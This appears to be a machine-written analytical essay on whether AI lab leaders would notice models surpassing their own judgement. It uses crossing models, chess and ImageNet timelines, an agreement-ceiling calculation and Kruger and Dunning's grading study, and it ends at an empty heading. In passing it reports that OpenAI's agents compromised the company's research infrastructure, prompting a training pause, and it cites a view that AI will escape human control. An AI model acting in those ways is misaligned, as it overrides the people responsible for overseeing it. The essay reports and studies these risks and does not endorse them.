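# Whether AI lab leaders would recognise models smarter than themselves, and how elites react to being surpassed

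## What it means for a model to be smarter than the people in charge of it

A small number of people decide whether to train and release the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and when to stop. Most of them work at a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have to judge, for example, how dangerous a model is or whether the tests that cleared it can be trusted. Models outperform people at a growing number of tasks. If a model comes to make these judgements better than the people who control it, it matters whether those people can tell, and whether they would then decide anything differently.

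Some AI lab leaders worry that so few people hold power over AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design it. Altman still feared in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026). That November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not specify an initial limit or say who would check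 that companies kept to it. Any such limit would also work only if somebody could tell how a model's ability compares with a person's.

### Crossing, recognition and decision

A crossing is the moment a model begins to outperform a given person or group at a stated task. Recognition is a person's belief, right or wrong, that a model now outperforms them at something they care about. That belief may or may not change the person's decisions.

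Imagine a taxi driver with twenty years' experience who installs a navigation app. Over one winter, the app's routes become faster than the driver's own by an average of two minutes a trip. The driver does not recognise that the app has become better, because nobody drives both routes in the same traffic, and the one time the app led into a closed street is easier to remember than fifty small savings. In spring, the taxi firm circulates a comparison of several thousand trips, and the driver accepts that the app is better. Recognising this does not change the driver's decision to keep to the old routes, because passengers like someone who knows the city and the driver earns fare for the extra two minutes.

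People can also believe they have been surpassed when they haven't, or defer without believing it. For example, a newcomer may trust the app in a district it maps badly, or the firm may order every driver to follow the app, whatever the drivers think of it.

The same gaps limit what any one piece of evidence about an AI company can prove. A test score can establish that a model has surpassed the people in charge. An executive's public statement is weak evidence that they recognise this, since executives also have investors and regulators to think of. A halt to training is a decision, but it may have another cause. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks that summer after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had compromised its research infrastructure. The security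 failure was reason enough for that pause, whether or not anyone at the company believed that a model had better judgment than they did.

### Three meanings of "smarter"

In the narrowest sense, a model is smarter than a person at a task when it scores higher on it, for example by winning the game or finding more of the bugs. That advantage is real, but it is poor evidence of how the two would compare on a different task.

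People also call a model smarter when it gets better results across most tasks. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on what counts as "most" and which humans it is compared with. A model could meet the definition and still be worse than the chief executive at the chief executive's job, or it could be better at that job but fall short of the definition because it cannot mend a boiler or nurse a patient.

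A single number for general ability would make such comparisons easier, and OpenAI has suggested one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a text of N pieces and gives the piece that actually comes next, at each step i, the probability pᵢ. Its perplexity is then

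exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that always divides its probability evenly among ten continuations has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better prediction. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison is helpful up to a point. IQ is informative about people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Models' scores also tend to rise together, but with gaps that would surprise someone used to testing people. Perplexity can rank models against one another, which is the use Pachocki proposed, but it doesn't show when a model begins to judge better than a board of directors.

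Pachocki (2026) had made a similar point two months earlier in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki wrote that the intelligence that comes from training ever larger models is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that a model can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Pachocki added that as models pass people in more respects, it becomes harder to know exactly how capable they are.

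The most important sense of "smarter" for this subject is better judgement on the questions leaders themselves decide, such as whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough, which line of research deserves the computing power, and whether a rival's progress justifies haste. This sense also has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output. There are few cases for comparing a model's record on leaders' questions with the leaders' own.

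People also change what they count as smart as AI improves. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, recounts a conversation in which the writer's friend said that AI had already reached humanlike intelligence, and that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, maybe even superhuman. A leader who raises the standard with every new model can put off recognising a smarter one indefinitely without being proved wrong. A claim that a model has surpassed someone is therefore of little use unless it specifies the task and the person.

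### Uneven ability and outcome checks

A model can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Researchers also call this uneven ability a "jagged frontier", a phrase OpenAI used as the subtitle of a second report on its own research, the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. An engineer who had seen the agents do only one of these jobs would badly misjudge how well they do the other.

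Training is part of the explanation. Pachocki wrote that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Company priorities also contribute. Pachocki believed that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics in particular, but said that it had put other work first.

A model's abilities are uneven, so it does not surpass a person all at once. A sceptical leader can find something simple that the model gets wrong and conclude that little has changed, while an enthusiastic leader can watch the same model do something no human could and then trust it with a matter it handles badly.

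An outcome check protects a judge from error by testing an answer without relying on the judge's own skill. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can see who won a game. A manager who cannot program can see whether a program runs, and a computer can verify a formal proof that no human reader has followed to the end.

AI labs rely heavily on tasks with checkable outcomes when they measure their models. OpenAI, for example, used an AI classifier to assess how often agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and counted only tasks whose true outcome could be determined. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but the figures don't measure how well agents handled requests whose success is a matter of opinion.

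Lab leaders mostly make decisions whose outcomes are hard to check. A board that delays a release never sees what would have happened without the delay. It makes few such decisions, and the effects of a bad one may take years to show. Where outcomes are easy to check, developers can reward good ones in training, so models improve quickly and outsiders can see the improvement. Because leaders' decisions lack such checks, models may surpass leaders at them later than at other work, and there will be no clear measure of when it happens. Skill could also carry over from checkable work to these decisions, in which case models would surpass leaders sooner, but it would be just as hard to see. How far skill carries over is difficult to predict, and Pachocki conceded that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training.

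### Who the leaders are and what they can decide

Lab leaders are the executives, board members and research heads who decide what an AI company trains, releases or stops. At OpenAI they include Altman, Brockman and Pachocki. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk controls the company that makes the Grok models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, announced in August 2026 that he would move from its day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

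A proposal OpenAI made in September 2026 shows how few people a single decision can involve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documents would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The article listed a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. One part of the scheme doesn't rely on anyone's judgement at the time, because the training run should pause automatically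 if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set period.

"Elites" here means everyone with unusual influence over AI or unusual standing in their field, including lab leaders, senior officials, and leading scientists and engineers. Officials do not run the training, but they can attach legal duties to it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Officials depend largely on the companies for knowledge of unreleased models. Axios reported that OpenAI spent a week in the summer of 2026 briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a model it had not yet released.

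Scientists and engineers rarely make the final decision to release a model. Their influence comes from choosing research goals and checking results, and leaders who cannot follow a proof or a piece of code rely on their judgment. Leaders will therefore often learn that a model is smarter than they are from specialists it has already surpassed.

### The question in 2013

In 2013, before any of these models existed, Luke Muehlhauser questioned whether the world's top decision-makers would handle AI well in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He noted that these elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, that otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and that AI might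 arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

Muehlhauser also presented a hopeful argument, without endorsing it, and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this argument, human-level AI will probably give visible signals in advance, because performance in vision, speech, games and other fields mostly improves along smooth curves. Elites who see the signals are likely to take safety measures, as they did against asteroids, and if they do, all will be well. The argument runs from AI reaching human level, to elites recognising it, to elites deciding what to do, and Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals above 10%, noted that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to be insufficient.

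The doubt about signals is now much weaker. Axios reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly speaking of the arrival of AGI. Muehlhauser's other two doubts still apply.

In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser gave "probably not" as his current answer and collected other people's stated opinions, warning that they represented no particular group. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that some AI would sooner or later cross a threshold of intelligence and escape human control. Dai thought elites might try at the last minute to slow progress, but probably too late to make a difference. The economist James Miller expected trouble even from elites who saw the danger in time. Two rival powers might both understand that haste could destroy the world and hurry anyway, since each would fear losing to the other and be tempted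 to overtake a rival that slowed down.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. Christiano expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with people in all areas was coming, and thought that researchers and governments would turn to safety as this became clear. Each problem of controlling AI would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, so people would get practice. Developers would also have commercial reasons to solve these problems, much as they do to make systems more capable.

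Dai and Christiano disagree most about whether danger arrives at a threshold or grows gradually. Models have surpassed people one task at a time, which supports Christiano's view that it grows gradually. This uneven progress gives less support to the expectation that serious observers will see clearly how they compare with the models, because there are so few ways to check leaders' decisions against outcomes.

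### What models can do in December 2026

The strongest models have solved long-standing problems in mathematics and, in Pachocki's words, are "becoming superhuman" at breaking in and out of computer systems. Udinmwen reported in November that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's count, the agents were working 3.1 days for every day its human researchers worked. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

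## The argument that AI will pass lab leaders one after another

Lab leaders differ in ability, so a steadily improving model would not overtake them all on the same day. If it passed a few of them early, those few could warn the rest while the rest could still check the model's work. The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. The abilities of AI models keep rising.
2. Lab leaders sit at different points in the human range, which is the span of ability at a task from beginners to the best living person.
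3. Models therefore pass different leaders at different times.
4. Each leader notices when a model passes them.
5. Noticing changes what the leader decides about safety.

Different people defend different steps of this argument. The hopeful argument that Muehlhauser presented in 2013 comes closest to including all the steps, but it was about elites as a group and did not depend on differences between individual members.

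Altman has expressed the first step as a formula in which a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, according to *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026). Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, and models would improve for as long as companies could keep multiplying what they spend. Companies also hope that AI will speed up its own development. Axios reported in August 2026 that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which Weng co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Some former doubters now accept that progress will continue. Earlier in 2026, George Hotz, a programmer who blogs as geohot, expected it to level off. In November, Hotz called that expectation "dumb" in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026).

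Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described the second and third steps in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). In his slow scenario, models take fifty years to go from matching the average person to matching Einstein. During those years, some people are still smarter than the models and can test them and build institutions for working with them. Alexander thought at the time that progress would be much faster than this.

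Christiano's expectation that researchers and governments would see human-level AI coming supports the fourth step, and Hotz is an example of it. Hotz could name tasks that particular models do better: OpenAI's Astra 6.2 often writes a better solution to a small programming problem than Hotz would, and Google's Gemini Neon writes better low-level code for graphics chips. Programmers can run both versions and compare them, but Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* points out that people often can't make such a comparison. Self-driving cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds. A model that detected cancers too faint for any doctor to see would at first appear to be making mistakes, and nobody would learn otherwise without checking the same patients later.

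The fifth step has mixed support. Being overtaken made Hotz take AI safety more seriously. He would welcome a pause in AI development if one could happen by magic, but fears that a real one would concentrate power. According to Huxiu's *AI发展警告* (2026), Altman told the Financial Times in 2025 that he did not feel smarter than o3, a model OpenAI had just released, and that he was not worried at all. Pachocki called for restraint. Axios quoted his view that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. But his reason was the state of safety research, which could justify slowing down even if no model had yet surpassed any leader.

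### A simple model of the crossings

IQ tests score people on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI models had a place on this scale too, and that lab leaders scored between 130 and 160. About one person in 44 scores at least 130, and about one in 32,000 scores at least 160. A model that starts at M and gains v points a year passes a leader who scores x after

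t = (x − M) / v years.

A model that gains v points a year then takes 30/v years to go from passing the lowest-scoring leader to passing the highest. That is six years at 5 points a year, one year at 30, and three months at 120.

Most decisions at a company need more than one person. A hypothetical board has five directors, who score 130, 135, 142, 150 and 160, and each starts voting for caution once the model passes them. The board has a cautious majority when the model passes the median director, at 142. If the model gains 5 points a year, that majority forms 2.4 years after the model passes the first director and 3.6 years before it passes the last. If it gains 120 points a year, the majority forms about five weeks after the model passes the first director.

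Other voting rules make other leaders decisive. The proposal described earlier for reviewing training runs would let any one of several senior managers veto a run, so a veto could come as soon as the model passed the lowest-scoring manager. If all of them had to agree to stop a run, it could not be stopped until the model had passed the highest-scoring manager.

Leaders also take time to notice that a model has passed them. Suppose each director needs six months. At 5 points a year, the model gains only 2.5 points in that time. At 120 points a year it gains 60, so when the lowest-scoring director notices, the model is at 190, 30 points above the best director. Differences between leaders give useful warning only if the first leader to be passed notices before the model has passed the rest.

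If AI speeds up AI research, the rate v will grow. Suppose the model is gaining 5 points a year when it passes the first director, and this rate doubles every year. It then passes everyone in about 2.4 years instead of six. The first 15 points take 1.6 years and the last 15 take nine months, so the time between crossings is shortest for the leaders near the top. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning from AI pioneers that the world is not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion" of this type. People disagree about how close one is. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, noted that Ramez Naam had argued on the same blog in September that it was not imminent. Smith also doubted that AI safety debates should centre on the question.

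### How quickly AI crosses the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Muehlhauser once directed, has long argued that AI will cross the human range quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* summarises his reasoning. People tend to imagine that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is about as large as the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, but it is tiny by comparison when measured by evolutionary time, number of neurons or brain structure. A model that took decades to reach an ordinary person's level could therefore match Einstein a day later.

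In Alexander's FAQ, the time a model takes to go from average human intelligence to Einstein's depends heavily on how far apart the scale places them. In the slow scenario, the average person is at 100, Einstein is at 200, and models gain two points a year, so the climb takes fifty years. Alexander then moved the average person to 98 and Einstein to 100, to reflect how little evolution had to change to produce an Einstein. At the same two points a year, a model gets from one to the other in one year.

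Katja Grace replied in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) with examples of machines that had already crossed the human range at particular tasks. Chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before one beat the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two decades. She argued that if general ability combines many narrow skills, and each crosses the human range slowly and at a different time, general ability will probably not cross it much faster.

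AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, later put dates on several of these crossings:

| Task | Reached beginner level | Reached or neared the best humans | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

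The chess record uses Elo ratings, which are computed from game results so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures how long computers took to go from 800, a beginner's rating, to 2882, the highest any human had reached. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a diagram whose sources the group could not find. The end date is 2006, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov nine years earlier, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

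The other dates also involve judgement. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had no good data on early programs and could say only that they were better than beginners by 1987. For draughts, AI Impacts (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, chose the year when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. The draws are evidence that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but not that it was better.

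In StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, the program AlphaStar beat a strong professional but did not face the best in the world. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, therefore dated only when it reached a high professional level. Many observers said AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed. If AlphaStar had to issue commands at human speed, the date when AI crossed the human range might be later.

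Image classification is the exception, because programs crossed the human range quickly. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture contains. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five untrained people as its beginners, whose median error was 19%. A trained annotator had an error of 5.1%. The best program's error fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. But nobody classifies ImageNet pictures for a living, and the annotators had practised on only a few hundred. If people trained for it as chess players do, the best might do much better, in which case the crossing would have taken longer.

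Chess gives the best estimate of what a slow crossing would mean for people near the top. Programs gained 2,082 points in 49 years, or about 42 a year. The world's best player has a rating of about 2850, and the 10,000th-ranked player has roughly 2400. Under the Elo formula, a player who is d points stronger can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 450-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.93, so the 10,000th-ranked player would be badly outclassed by the champion. At 42 points a year, a program would need almost eleven years to close that gap. If lab leaders were spread as widely in the skills that matter for their decisions, and models improved at the pace of chess programs, the leaders whom models passed first would have years to persuade the others.

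Participants in an online exchange about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, applied the same idea to chief executives. One wrote that GPT-4 would not make a list of the world's 10,000 best chief executives, and that once a model ranked 9,999th, superintelligence would be less than a year away. Another cited the 450-point gap in chess and estimated, from AI Impacts' history, that programs had taken seven or eight years to cross it. The first participant conceded that the top 1,000 would have made the point better. The estimate of less than a year is hard to test because chief executives have no rating from which anyone could compile such a list.

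Chess may also be a poor guide to general AI. Grace suggested that progress in chess might have come mostly from better hardware, while general AI might advance through better algorithms or more data. General AI might also gain more from each increase in hardware. Doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points. For comparison, Grace roughly estimated the effect of doubling the size of a human brain. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations (1.1 to the seventh power is about 2). Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so a doubling would go with a rise in intelligence of about two standard deviations, which Grace valued at about 300 Elo points. An AI that scaled as brains do would therefore gain five to ten times as much from each doubling as chess programs did. Grace warned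 that each correlation in this estimate was problematic.

Another objection, from a reader of Grace's post, was that the range of human chess skill measures training as well as talent, because champions are far better than beginners partly through years of training. AI companies now give a model broad general training before it specialises in anything. The reader argued that the important question for general AI is how quickly improvements in that general training take a model past people, and that the range between untrained and highly trained people could make the crossing look slower than it will be.

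AI has recently improved much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) converts mathematics contest results into IQ-like scores by counting how few Americans in each year's age group do as well. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model reached the level needed to qualify for a selective national exam, which corresponds to a score of 144. In July 2026, two Chinese companies' systems achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to 177. That is a gain of 33 points in about two years, and at that rate a model would go from 130 to 160 in less than two years. The conversion exaggerates how rare the talent is, since most teenagers never enter these contests and each country can send only six to the Olympiad. The speed is still striking, because each of these school-age contests leads to the next and each is far harder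 than the last.

### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex had found Yudkowsky's reasoning convincing until Grace's data appeared to contradict it. He considered several explanations, including Grace's own, which was that harmful mutations arise in every generation and make some people worse at thinking than others. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to design and would be hard to improve. People could therefore differ widely even though their brains are almost identical. Alexander thought this did not solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seemed far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

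Human chess ability may vary widely because brains are bad at chess, but that would not explain the wide range in driving ability. Alexander compared the brain to a powerful gaming computer that can run only the building game Minecraft, so its owner has to make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator would be very slow, however fast the computer was. Weak chess players might be using their brains this inefficiently, while strong ones have found a way to use more of their capacity. Driving, however, relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved to handle, and self-driving cars had still spent years between the worst human drivers and the best.

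Alexander also considered whether the human range might be enormous. Mice might score 10, chimpanzees 20, the least able people 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A model improving at a steady rate would then spend most of its time inside the human range, as chess programs did, and leaders would have a long time to respond. But evolution produced the large gap between chimpanzees and people quickly, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, and later AI progress might be much faster than the progress of chess programs.

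Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average falls within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, have faster reflexes than any person but handle ice badly. Alexander found it surprising that the average would land there so often. This account fits today's models well, given the uneven results of OpenAI's agents. It also undermines the simple model above, which gave each leader and each AI model a single score.

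### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Brock objects to any talk of amounts of intelligence. An IQ score measures how far a person is from a group's average, not how much intelligence the person has, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Brock draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, and that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental abilities without showing that those abilities met this condition.

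If Brock is right, "5 points a year" has no fixed meaning, because a point near 130 may be a different amount of intelligence from a point near 160. The objection doesn't affect the order in which a model passes the leaders, which needs only a ranking, or the dates, which are in calendar time. But a model that took a year to get from the first leader to the second might take a week or a decade to reach the third, and no IQ-like score could predict which.

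*What AI scores while we can still keep score* cites Gabriel Alfour's stronger view that AI has no coherent IQ at all, and that the vague belief in one distorts debates about safety. People who picture AI's intelligence as a single rising line expect it to reach some level at which everyone will agree that AI has become too capable, so they can put off hard decisions until then. If there is no such line, that moment may never come, and each new result will impress some people and be easy for others to dismiss.

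The best reply is that models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. Larger models trained on more data tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a high score on one test is some evidence of ability at other tasks. Charles Spearman found the same pattern in children's mental tests in 1904 and inferred that a common ability lay behind it. Researchers can overstate the pattern in models if they count several versions of the same underlying model as separate models, but it is hard to explain away entirely.

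Yet even with a common factor, models can rank differently against people on different tasks. Each new model could improve equally at mathematics and management and still be far above people at one and below them at the other. A strong common factor would also make some warnings rarer, because if dangerous abilities rise together, a model is less likely to alarm people by showing one of them well before it has the rest.

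### The model with several skills

A more realistic version of the model scores each leader separately on each skill. Suppose an AI model is now at 140 for programming and gains 20 points a year, at 120 for assessing safety evidence and gains 10, and at 110 for negotiation and gains 5. Programming improves fastest because its results are easiest to check. Three leaders, with invented scores, would then have these crossings:

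| Leader | Programming | Assessing safety evidence | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research head | 150: in six months | 145: in 2.5 years | 120: in 2 years |
| Chief executive | 120: a year ago | 130: in 1 year | 150: in 8 years |
| Board member | 100: two years ago | 125: in six months | 140: in 6 years |

The model passes the chief executive at different times in different skills. It already programs better, will assess safety evidence better in a year, and will remain the worse negotiator for another eight years.

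For a decision about releasing a dangerous model, the most important skill is assessing safety evidence. The model surpasses two of the three leaders at this within a year. But if leaders feel overtaken only when a model beats them at what they do best, the research head will feel overtaken after six months, when the model becomes the better programmer, the board member after six years and the chief executive after eight. A majority of the three would therefore be worse than the model at assessing safety evidence after one year, but it would take six years for a majority to feel overtaken. The research head, who would feel overtaken first, is the last of the three to be surpassed at assessing safety evidence.

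These figures prove nothing about real companies, but they show that when models pass leaders of differing ability one by one, the leaders who feel overtaken may not be the ones whose judgement has fallen behind. Hotz noticed promptly because the models were better at programming, which Hotz cares about and can check. Leaders who pride themselves on judging people or markets have much less evidence to judge by.

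### Why leaders who notice might still wait

Leaders could all recognise when AI passes one of them and still do nothing, because each is watching how the others react. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) based this concern on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups failed to report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

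If the three students had each acted as they would have alone, all three would have stayed silent in only about one group in 64. In fact, all three stayed silent in most groups, because each looked to the others for a sign of danger and saw people trying to appear calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

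Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AI, because people could always argue about what an advance meant. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Leading researchers had also said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with the tools they had, no longer found their work difficult, or were impressed by how smart their AI seemed compared with a person. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late. Companies pay their best engineers to work on whatever is still hard, so the work feels hard however far the field has advanced.

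Yudkowsky also thought experts had little basis for their confidence that AGI was distant. At one conference, most of a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered, both tentatively.

Part of this now looks too pessimistic, because the heads of leading companies speak openly of AGI's arrival and an executive who says AI is becoming very capable no longer risks looking foolish. Saying one's own company should stop is harder, since it may cost colleagues money and hand the lead to a rival. A board could carry on even though most of its directors privately want to stop, if each is waiting for someone else to propose it.

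Companies can reduce this problem by agreeing on a response in advance. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* recommends that developers monitor how quickly a model improves during training, and stop and audit the model whenever it improves unusually fast. This rule can take effect without anyone admitting to being outperformed or being the first to look frightened. But the developer has to decide beforehand what rate of improvement is too fast, and keep to that decision when stopping becomes expensive.

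## Experiments on recognising people more skilled than oneself

A leader who can't check a model's answer against outcomes can still judge it by working out their own answer and comparing the two. People often judge one another this way. The method is good at identifying people less skilled than the judge, but it limits how skilled anyone else can appear.

### The agreement ceiling

Imagine a judge who is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and scores other people by how often they agree with the judge. Take someone who is right with probability q and whose errors are independent of the judge's. The two agree when both are right, which happens 0.8q of the time, and when both are wrong, which happens 0.2(1 − q) of the time. To the judge, this person's accuracy appears to be

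0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

To a judge who is right 80% of the time and grades others against their own answers, an equally accurate person appears 68% accurate. Someone who is 95% accurate appears 77% accurate, and someone who never makes a mistake appears 80% accurate. The judge ranks these people correctly and can therefore pick the best of several candidates. But the judge's own answers score 100%, because they are being compared with themselves. Even a judge who knows their own accuracy is 80% never sees anyone score higher than that.

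A judge who knew the formula could work backwards from 77% agreement to 95% accuracy, but only if they knew their own error rate and were sure that the other person's errors were independent of theirs, which is often not the case. A colleague with the same training who made exactly the same mistakes as the judge would appear 100% accurate, and so better than someone who made no mistakes.

Checking answers against outcomes removes the ceiling, because each person's score is then their true accuracy. To tell which of two people is better at yes-or-no questions, the judge only needs to check the questions they disagree on, since exactly one of them is right on each.

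| Other person's true accuracy | Accuracy the judge sees | Disagreements per 100 questions | Disagreements where the other person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 80% | 68% | 32 | 16 |
| 95% | 77% | 23 | 19 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 | 20 |

The judge disagrees with the 95% accurate person in 23 of 100 cases and is wrong in 19 of those 23. Without a way to check who is right, the judge counts all 23 as the other person's mistakes.

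### Kruger and Dunning's grading experiment

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing one. Unskilled people would then have a "dual burden" of making mistakes and being unable to tell that they have made them or that other people have done better. This became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Most of the evidence concerned how people rated themselves, but the third study also tested how well they judged others.

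In that study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Each question underlined part of a sentence, and the student either accepted it or chose one of four rewordings. The students then estimated how they ranked among their classmates. Four to six weeks later, the researchers brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each received five classmates' completed tests and estimated how many answers each classmate had got right. The students knew that the five tests had the same average score and spread as the whole class's. They then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves.

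The top group judged their classmates more accurately. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. They were wrong by about two questions per test, and the bottom group by about three and a half.

Only the top group revised their self-ratings significantly. They put their test performance at about the 70th percentile before grading and the 80th afterwards, but their true average was the 89th. The bottom group averaged the 10th percentile but put themselves at the 61st before grading and the 65th afterwards. Their ratings of their general grammar ability fell slightly, from the 67th percentile to the 63rd. Both of the bottom group's changes were small enough to be due to chance.

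The students who revised their self-ratings therefore did so because their classmates were worse than they had expected. The experiment provides little evidence on whether skilled people recognise someone better, since the top group had hardly anyone better to look at. The bottom group saw better work and didn't lower their opinion of themselves, but with only 17 people the study could have missed a modest change.

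*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a later study that found the same pattern among medical students who watched videotapes of other students interviewing patients. The best interviewers raised their self-ratings, bringing them closer to their supervisors' views, while the worst did not change theirs.

Kruger and Dunning also tried teaching people to see their errors. They gave 140 students a logic test and then briefly trained half of them to solve such problems. The training helped students recognise the limits of their ability, according to a review of this research in *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič, 2024). But this remedy works by making people competent, and nobody can train a lab leader to the level of a model that is better than every human.

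### Why the best are harder to identify than the worst

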